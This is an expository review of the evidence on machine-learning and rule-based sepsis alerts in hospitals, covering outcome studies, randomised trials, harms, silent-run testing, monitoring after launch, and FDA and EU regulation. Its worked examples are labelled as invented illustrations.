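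Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews it along with eight other studies of deployed systems. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

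Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened at a hospital without TREWS. Taj and colleagues also rate the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and a quick confirmation may reflect how clear the diagnosis is, how the illness is developing or how many staff are on duty.

A hypothetical group of 2,000 flagged patients shows how strong this effect could be. Of those with an obvious infection, 10% die, compared with 25% of the rest, whose illness is confusing. In this example, a prompt response changes nobody's chance of survival, and doctors simply confirm obvious cases faster.

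| Deaths | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious infection | 86 of 860 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Confusing illness | 85 of 340 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| All patients | 171 of 1,200 (14.3%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |

The difference is about 3.3 points, the same as in the study, although the response had no effect. Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the records include how obvious each case was. The bias could also hide a real benefit, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look most ill and are most likely to die.

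Sorting patients by when the alert came causes a related problem. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, a Society of Hospital Medicine conference abstract, evaluated a hospital's own alert amid dissatisfaction with Epic's model. It suggests the customised alert may be more timely and accurate than Epic's, but found no sign that it sped up treatment. Patients whose alert came before antibiotics received them a median of 0.9 hours later than patients whose alert came afterwards. When a patient gets antibiotics within minutes of arriving, there is little time for an alert to come first, so the quickest treatments collect in the second group, and the difference doesn't show that the alert slowed doctors down.

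### Before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022 in the two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. Nurses saw the alert when they opened a patient's chart. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly results before launch to forecast results without the alerts, allowing for season, age, illness, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were. The sepsis bundle in the table consists of lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids, with time limits.

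| | Before launch | Forecast without alerts | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Mortality was 1.9 points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 lives in five months. Only 0.8 points of that gap came from a fall in mortality from its earlier level. The other 1.1 points came from a rise that the model forecast. A rise is plausible because sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, when most of the alert period fell. But the model had only about 23 monthly values for estimating the seasonal pattern, and the pandemic affected many of them.

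The change in treatment also looks small beside the change in survival. About 58 more patients received the full bundle than the forecast implied. If the alerts saved 22 lives through the bundle alone, the bundle would have saved more than a third of those 58 patients. Bundle completion may not capture some improvements in care, since antibiotics given after 30 minutes count the same as those given after two and a half hours.

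The alerts may also have changed who counted as septic. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before launch and 7.9 a day afterwards, about 110 more in total than the earlier rate would have produced. If these 110 were mildly ill patients who met the definition only because alerts led staff to culture and treat them, and all of them survived, mortality among the other 1,042 would be 10.5%, about the same as before launch. Winter infections could equally explain the extra cases. Median SOFA scores and lactate levels were the same in both periods, but milder illness in a tenth of the patients would hardly change the medians.

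Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the benefit. Nurses answered about 55% of alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose nurses closed the alert without answering. However, patients whose nurses answered that treatment was already in progress received antibiotics 19 hours sooner. The alert can't have caused treatment that had already begun. Patients whose nurses answered "no infection suspected" also received antibiotics 13 hours sooner, though that difference could be due to chance. Only about 6% of alerts went unanswered, and those patients were probably unusual in other ways.

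Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the specialist referral centre. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality-improvement project ran at the same time, and they call for randomised trials.

### Other comparisons over time

A software vendor's model produced a similar pattern in children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments in one health system, with 741 sepsis cases before the alert and 1,114 after it. The average time to the first antibiotic dose fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and fluids started 16.7 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits, so here too the later group may have included milder cases.

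Hospitals in north-west London used a digital alert that checked patients' records for signs of sepsis in real time. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from the regional research collaboration ARC Northwest London, reports 14% lower mortality among flagged patients and a 35% higher chance of receiving intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Both figures are relative. If 10% of flagged patients would otherwise have died, a 14% reduction means 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but if 3% would have died, it means 0.4 fewer.

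Hospitals often introduce alerts along with training, new protocols or a new record system, any of which could lower mortality. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) uses a natural experiment across four National Health Service trusts to separate these effects. One trust introduced a paper screening tool in April 2016, and two introduced digital alerts in May 2016 and April 2017. The fourth, the control, introduced a new electronic record in 2019 but no screening tool. If deaths fall as much with the paper tool or the new record system as with the digital alerts, the alerts are probably not the cause.

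Staggered launches allow a stronger comparison. Taj and colleagues describe a programme across 19 US hospitals that used an alert for general deterioration, not specifically sepsis. Remote nurses reviewed the alerts and called the hospital's rapid response team when necessary. The analysis compared 15,487 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold after the local launch with 28,462 at hospitals still waiting to start. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Because the analysis included everyone who reached the threshold, differences between prompt and slow responders could not bias it as they could in the TREWS study. The hospitals that launched first may still have had better staffing or software.

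### Randomised trials in emergency care

Randomisation removes most of these problems, but the trials have mainly been too small to measure mortality.

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 598 adults with sepsis at the main emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland between August and December 2019. Half received standard care. For the others, a flag also appeared in the record and the software notified the department's pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* confirms that the model was Epic's, and it must have been version 1 given the dates. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5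 for those without it.

Neither hospital mortality (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at low risk of bias, but it had only one site, and its design can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist's involvement. A pharmacist who prepares the drug early could speed up treatment even with a mediocre model, and version 1 performed poorly in most outside tests.

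Three other trials tested whether alerts sped up treatment. A Thai trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024), which Taj and colleagues review, randomised emergency-department shifts to a machine-learning alert or a rule-based one. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) introduced a machine-learning alert in steps across four children's departments. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) paged reminders to clinicians whose patients were at risk of missing part of the three-hour bundle.

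| Trial | Patients analysed | Measure of care | With alert | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 598 adults | Median time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Thailand | 574 adults | Antibiotics within an hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Children's departments | 1,331 children | Antibiotics and a fluid bolus within an hour | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| Reminder pages | 1,377 patients | Full bundle delivered | 22.7% | 17.1% |

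In Thailand the median time to antibiotics was already short and fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The children's alert also did not reduce the proportion who went into shock, although staff liked it and kept it after the trial. It fired rarely, and the trial's estimate of its effect on timely treatment was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% lower odds to 88% higher.

Mortality in the reminder trial was 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without. Each group had about 690 patients, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly three percentage points either way. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as COMPOSER's, but it found no sign of one. Clinical Trials Arena reported another trial, in which software gave doctors feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with SEP-1, the US quality measure, was 82.9% in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other, but intensive-care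 admissions and 30-day mortality did not differ significantly among the 301 patients.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies published before June 2024, with 3,409 septic patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients with alerts received antibiotics about five minutes sooner, but that difference could also be due to chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to recommend screening and ask guideline panels to reconsider.

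A much larger trial, Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, randomised 25,668 emergency patients who met the SIRS criteria to a nurse alert, a prescriber alert, both or neither. The trial registry lists it as completed. It mainly tests whether the alerts speed up treatment.

### SCREEN and the problem of time

Arabi and colleagues ran SCREEN, the largest completed trial with published mortality results, on general wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert used a fixed rule instead of a trained model and fired when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria within 12 hours.

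*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (2021) describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. The 45 wards formed nine groups of five, and the groups switched on the alert one after another at planned intervals of two months. Before a ward's turn, its software calculated alerts without showing them to staff.

Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4% of patients who triggered an alert received fluids within 12 hours on wards where staff could see the alerts, compared with 6.8% on wards where the alerts were hidden. The figures for lactate tests were 14.2% and 10.3%. Of the 29,442 screened patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 unscreened patients. After adjustment for ward and period, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval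 7% to 23%).

The adjustment is legitimate in principle. Screened patients mostly came late in the trial, so a worsening of patients' health during the pandemic would hide a benefit in the raw figures. In this invented example, alerts lower mortality by 15% in both halves of a trial:

| Deaths | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 240 of 8,000 (3.0%) | 51 of 2,000 (2.6%) |
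| Second half | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 272 of 8,000 (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) | 323 of 10,000 (3.2%) |

The adjustment is valid only if changes over time affected all wards alike. In SCREEN, some wards took COVID-19 patients, while others became intensive care units and temporarily left the analysis. On admission, 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients. The adjusted figure would overstate the benefit if wards still waiting for alerts received sicker patients in the later months, and understate it if wards with alerts did.

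Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the raw difference in deaths is negligible and that the trial should have counted deaths after discharge. The second point is fair, because patients who went home and died there within 90 days counted as survivors. The article also puts the raw benefit at one death avoided per 1,000 patients, but the raw death rate was slightly higher with screening.

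The size of the effect is harder to explain than its direction. By the trial's estimate, screening avoided one death for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths. The alerts seem to have brought early fluids to about 330 extra patients and new antibiotics to about 370, and many of these were probably the same people. Unless the alerts helped in other ways, the extra treatment would need to have saved roughly two in five of these patients. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, mentions better communication between nurses and doctors as another way the alerts may have helped. Staff on the unscreened wards also saw some alerts, for instance when patients moved between wards, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

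### The evidence from intensive care

None of these trials tested alerts in intensive care, and the review by Taj and colleagues excluded closed intensive care units. According to *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026), most research in that setting still focuses on developing models.

*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) found only one randomised trial of an artificial-intelligence alert in emergency or intensive care. The trial tested a model called InSight on 142 patients. Hospital mortality was 9.0% with the alert and 21.3% without it, and the average stay was 10.3 days compared with 13.0.

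Those percentages correspond to about 6 deaths among 67 patients and 16 among 75. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1 to 24 percentage points, so the true benefit could be tiny. A 58% fall in deaths is much larger than any later study has found, and small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. The guideline lists the use of artificial intelligence as a question for future research.

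Results from wards and emergency departments are weak evidence of how well sepsis alerts work in intensive care. Intensive care nurses watch patients closely, and many patients already receive antibiotics, so an alert has less room to speed up treatment. But septic shock, for which the evidence for fast treatment is strongest, is more common in intensive care. A trial would be needed to determine which matters more.

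### Harms from acting on alerts

SCREEN measured possible harms as well as deaths. The table gives its adjusted results as approximate numbers per 1,000 ward admissions. A code blue is an emergency call, usually for a cardiac arrest. Antibiotics make *C. difficile* infection more likely.

| Outcome per 1,000 admissions | Without alerts | Estimated change with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 31 | 5 fewer |
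| Treatment with vasopressors | 28 | 4 fewer |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 20 | 2 fewer |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 36 | 7 more |
| Code blue | 6 | 1 to 2 more |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 5 | 1 to 2 more |

The figures in every row were adjusted in similar ways, so anyone who accepts the fall in deaths has to take the rise in kidney treatment seriously too. The screened group had a larger share of COVID-19 patients, which may explain some of that rise, because the disease can damage the kidneys. According to the trial summary, different antibiotic choices may have contributed to both the kidney treatment and the *C. difficile* infections, and more code blue calls may not mean more cardiac arrests.

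False alerts can lead staff to give unnecessary antibiotics. In SCREEN, 80.8% of alerted patients on screened wards started a new antibiotic during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% on unscreened wards. Across all patients, however, the average number of days without antibiotics was almost identical. Tarabichi and colleagues found no difference in antibiotic or fluid use, so faster treatment doesn't necessarily involve more of either.

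Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, but their figures allow a rough estimate. COMPOSER sent about 235 alerts a month, and earlier tests had put its PPV at 20.1%, so about 188 a month were false. If one in ten false alerts led staff to give antibiotics that the patient would not otherwise have received, about 90 people would have been treated unnecessarily over the five months in which the alerts may have saved 22 lives. Many doctors would accept that exchange, but it looks much worse if the true number of lives saved was close to zero.

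Alerts also lead to extra tests. Staff took blood cultures from 60.3% of alerted patients on SCREEN's screened wards and 49.9% on the other wards. In the trial of reminder pages, 69.0% of patients in the paged group had no positive culture, and doctors stopped antibiotics early in 35.1%. Both figures were nearly the same in the group without pages. Cultures are often negative in sepsis, but the early stops suggest that many patients whose care the pages sped up did not need antibiotics for long.

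False reassurance is the hardest harm to measure. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, so about one septic patient in five would trigger no alert. A nurse relying on the system might wait longer before calling a doctor about one of those patients. A wrong answer to an alert can cause a similar delay, because "no infection suspected" turned off COMPOSER's alerts on that patient for eight hours. The TREWS analysis could not detect this harm because it included only patients the system had flagged. The COMPOSER and SCREEN results include patients who triggered no alert, so any deaths from false reassurance among them count against the systems, but neither study reports those patients' outcomes separately.

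## Testing before launch and oversight afterwards

A hospital can find many of these problems before an alert reaches a nurse. In a careful launch, the hospital first tests the model on stored data, then has it score current patients without showing staff the results, and finally turns on the alerts a few units at a time.

### From stored data to full release

In a replay, engineers store the messages that the hospital's systems send to the live feed, along with their arrival times, and later run the model on them in the order they arrived. At the 09:00 run, the model lacks the lactate result that the laboratory filed at 09:25, just as on the unit. A replay can cover a month of care in hours, and engineers can use it to compare silencing rules or ways of filling gaps in the data on the same patients. It also exposes mapping errors, such as creatinine in the wrong unit. It can't detect faults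 that occur before the messages are stored or show whether nurses will chart differently once alerts depend on their entries.

Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, tests the rest of the system under the load of a real shift, including the timer, the prediction service and the connection between them. It also shows how many alerts staff would have received, and how many of the correct ones would have come before the first culture or antibiotic order. If no other sepsis alert is running, the labels are not influenced by alerts.

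The alert rate becomes clear within a week or two, but sensitivity takes far longer. The invented 20-bed unit had about 3.5 new sepsis cases a week. If the model's true sensitivity is 60%, the uncertainty shrinks slowly:

| Length of silent run | Septic patients | Margin of error on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 14 | ±26 points |
| 6 months | 91 | ±10 points |
| 2 years | 364 | ±5 points |

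Several units or hospitals can pool their results to shorten the wait, at the cost of hiding differences between them.

The hospital can then use the silent scores to set its alert threshold. It should choose the threshold using data from the earlier weeks and check it on the later ones, because a threshold looks better on the patients used to choose it than on new ones. Silent data can show whether the available staff could handle the expected alerts, but not how they will respond to them.

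Only a staged release can show that. If the hospital turns on alerts in a few units at a time, in random order, it can compare response rates and time to antibiotics between units with and without them. But the hospital will almost never learn whether the alerts save lives. In the invented hospital from the previous section, alerts lowered sepsis mortality from 15% to about 14.6%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 106,000 septic patients in each group.

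After launch, reviewers need to read the charts of some patients who triggered no alert, because any missed cases are among them. This is slow work. In the first section's example, 20 of the 785 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a reviewer who reads 100 of their charts can expect to find two or three cases and may find none. FDA (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary for a commercial sepsis alert, describes a way to reduce the reading. Software first set aside hospital stays with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians then read the rest, along with a sample of the stays that the software had set aside, to check for errors.

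The hospital should also decide before launch what would make it switch the alerts off, and who has the authority to do so. The limits below are invented:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| No new laboratory results in the feed for an hour | Suspend scoring and tell staff that alerts are off |
| Alert rate outside its usual limits for two weeks | Review charts, then adjust the threshold or pause |
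| Staff act on fewer than 5% of alerts in a month | Pause and interview staff |
| Reviewers find too few true alerts to justify the checks | Switch off |

The last rule uses chart review because alerts that prevent sepsis lower the positive predictive value (PPV) calculated from automatic labels. Telling staff about a suspension also matters, because a nurse who doesn't know about it may find the lack of alerts reassuring.

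### What a live score needs

A live model needs an interface that delivers new data, code that turns the data into the model's inputs, a service that calculates the score and a screen or message that reaches staff. Any of these can change without the others. To investigate a missed case months later, the hospital has to know which versions were running and exactly what the model received. A log entry for each score could contain:

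| Field | 09:00 run | 10:00 run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Version of the input code | 41 | 41 |
| Alert threshold | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lactate | none | 3.1 |
| Sample drawn | – | 08:40 |
| Result filed | – | 09:25 |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Action | none | alert sent |

Without this log, a reviewer who found a lactate of 3.1 drawn at 08:40 in the research database would not know why the model raised no alert at 09:00. The input code needs a version number as much as the model does, because a new laboratory code or unit can change scores even when the model stays the same.

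*SepsisAI Orchestrator* (Ospitia, Sanabria and García-Henao, 2026) describes an open-source system of this kind. One program converts patient records into a common format modelled on FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. A database stores the converted records, a prediction service runs an existing tree-based model, and a dashboard shows the scores, refreshing every ten seconds. Each part runs in its own container, packaged with everything it needs, so a hospital can replace or copy one part without changing the rest.

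The researchers tested how the system performed when many simulated clinicians requested scores at once. They aimed for 95% of requests to finish within half a second and fewer than 1% to fail.

| Simulated users | Copies of the prediction service | Time within which 95% of requests finished | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.09 seconds | 0% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.26 seconds | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.3 seconds | 17.4% |
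| 1,000 | 12 | 1.41 seconds | 0% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 1.86 seconds | 0% |

Twelve copies worked best because the test computer's processor could run 12 threads at once, and extra copies competed for them. No setup met the half-second target with 1,000 users, but this matters little for sepsis. A 1,000-bed hospital that scores every patient every 15 minutes needs about one score a second, and a 1.4-second delay is trivial compared with the hour a creatinine result can take.

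Ospitia and colleagues tested the system on one workstation, not in a hospital, using the intensive-care files from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge. They converted the whole dataset in advance and filled some gaps by interpolation. The test therefore included no late results, corrected values or failed feeds. The published design also lacks a log of the exact inputs behind each score. The dashboard requests a score when a clinician selects a patient, so the score may not reach a nurse who is looking elsewhere.

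### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. So about two in five of all hospitals used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally.

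Hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to run these checks. The survey covers all kinds of predictive models, including those for billing and scheduling, so the share of hospitals that tested their sepsis alert could be higher or lower.

### Reusing trial data when the model changes

A hospital has to test its model again after retraining it, even if the first tests were thorough. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a full randomised trial of every new version is unaffordable. Their trial design, BRIDGE, reuses data from patients in a trial of the old version if the new version would have flagged them too.

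Suppose a completed trial took patients whom the old model flagged and randomly assigned them to extra care or usual care. The new model can score the same patients from their stored records. If C is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flagged, then

benefit of extra care = C × (benefit in patients both models flag) + (1 − C) × (benefit in patients only the new model flags)

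The old trial supplies the estimate for patients both models flag, so the new trial recruits only those flagged by the new model alone. If each trial would otherwise need N patients and the two models flag equally many people, the new trial needs only N × (1 − C) patients, where C is the share of each model's flagged patients that the other also flags.

To see how large C might be for sepsis, Nercessian and colleagues trained several neural networks on 123,413 intensive-care stays from the eICU database to predict Sepsis-3 within six hours. One network used vital signs, laboratory results and fixed details such as age. Its top 5% of scores overlapped by 64.8% with those of its predecessor, which lacked the fixed details, and by 52.3% with those of a different type of network that used the same inputs. With these overlaps, a trial of 10,000 patients would need to recruit only 3,520 and 4,770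 new patients, respectively.

Those savings are probably overestimated. The margins of error on the overlap, less than half a point either way, are consistent with counting about 64,000 hourly scores rather than patients. But a trial recruits patients, and two models can flag the same patient several hours apart, and the extra care may have a different effect at each time. The study's simulated trial was also of breast-cancer screening rather than sepsis. In that simulation, reuse cut recruitment from 20,392 to 10,889 and saved about $2.85 million on scans.

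The method also assumes that a patient flagged by either model would receive the same care and have the same outcome. That is plausible for a scheduled scan, but staff respond to sepsis alerts partly according to how many false ones they have had, so a new model with fewer false alerts might help the same patient more. The old trial's data can't capture that difference. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for such problems, covering the patients, the outcome, the intervention and how closely clinicians follow the model. They also warn that changes in patients or care over time can make old data unusable. The formula ignores patients whom only the old model flagged, so a hospital would need a separate comparison to find out whether the new model misses patients whom the old one helped.

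### When US law treats a sepsis alert as a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016 the law has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from devices that take repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
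3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Its examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and alert a professional. In the agency's view, this software fails the third and fourth criteria because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. In another example, which applies closely to intensive care, software reads hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements from the health record to warn of deterioration. It also fails the first two criteria, because hourly readings form a pattern, whereas occasional routine vital signs generally do not.

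The 2026 revision relaxed some rules. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA no longer considers time-critical use under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth, because people under time pressure tend to over-rely on automated advice. The agency also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other criteria. This doesn't help a sepsis alert, which fails the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

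The guidance is not legally binding, and practice has differed from it. In 2022, when the FDA first used sepsis alerts as an example of a device, MedTech Dive reported that neither Epic's sepsis tool nor the one from Cerner, another health-record company, had clearance. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) notes that many sepsis tools have run as general decision support, without FDA review.

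### The two authorised tools

The FDA created a device class for sepsis prediction software in 2024. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, a consultancy's copy of FDA data, lists two products in that class, neither of them Epic's.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore (Prenosis) | Sepsis Flagging Device (Bayesian Health) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | April 2024 | April 2026 |
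| When it scores | Once, after staff order a blood culture | Continuously, within an hour of new data |
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis | Adults in emergency or hospital care, whether or not staff suspect sepsis |
| Inputs | Up to 22, including blood markers | 115, including medications and consultation orders |
| Output | Risk score and one of four risk groups | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
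| Intensive care | Not validated | Included |

A separate FDA clearance, FDA (2025), covers IntelliSep, a laboratory blood test for sepsis risk that doesn't monitor patients continuously.

FDA (2024) requires all software in this class to have clinical testing on patients who were not in the training data, a test of how missing inputs affect the output, and a plan for monitoring performance after launch. The manufacturer must look for the causes of any change in performance and tell users how well the device currently works.

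The Bayesian Health study covered 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals, 233 of which involved sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 84.6). It missed the company's goal of a lower confidence limit above 80%, which would have required a sensitivity of about 85%, but met the equivalent goal for specificity, at 89.5%. The FDA cleared the device on the evidence as a whole, including a positive predictive value of 11.7% per flag (221 correct flags out of 1,895).

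The study counted a flag as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after onset. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the company calls its product the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The clearance summary gives no lead time to support that claim and no separate results for intensive care. The model's inputs also include medications and consultation orders, which could reflect what doctors already suspect.

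### Planned updates and disclosure

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead describe future updates in advance. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on local patients, provided the inputs stayed the same and the new version matched the old one's sensitivity on patients held back from training. Adding a new blood marker would fall outside that plan.

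The Bayesian Health device has no such plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Its clearance took almost 14 months, from March 2025 to April 2026.

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers health-record vendors. Since January 2025, vendors that want federal certification have had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its inputs, its intended use and any outside validation. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. In December 2025, the government office responsible for it proposed dropping this disclosure requirement.

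### European rules

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation places it in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, as a missed sepsis case could. An independent body must then assess the software before it is sold. Hospitals can build and use their own devices under lighter rules only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

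The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this independent assessment. Manufacturers must design the system to log events automatically and allow human oversight, and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months. As with the US plans, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't require a new one. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

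### Whether stricter review would help

Epic's version 1 is the best argument for stricter review, because hospitals had used it for years before a Michigan study showed how many cases it missed. The FDA's requirements for separate test data and continued monitoring address the kinds of weakness that study exposed. Many hospitals don't run such checks themselves, and those with less money are less likely to. Medicare payments could also make review easier for companies to afford. Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment to help hospitals cover the cost of its cleared device.

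The main objection to review is that it suits a fixed product, whereas sepsis models need local adjustment. Even after local training, version 2 needed a different threshold at each of the four health systems that tested it. If each retrained version took 14 months to clear review, hospitals would have to keep using the old version in the meantime. At the German community hospital where alerts rose by almost half in three years, 14 months of drift would have raised the alert rate by about 15%. A vendor might also stop offering local training to avoid the paperwork.

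Advance plans for updates could resolve much of this conflict, but only if manufacturers write them and the FDA accepts local retraining under them. Stricter enforcement also wouldn't remove some limits of review. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's device even though it missed its own sensitivity goal, and based the clearance on accuracy, not on whether patients did better. Small hospitals without data scientists would gain most from outside review, while large ones that already test and retrain their own models would bear more of the delay.
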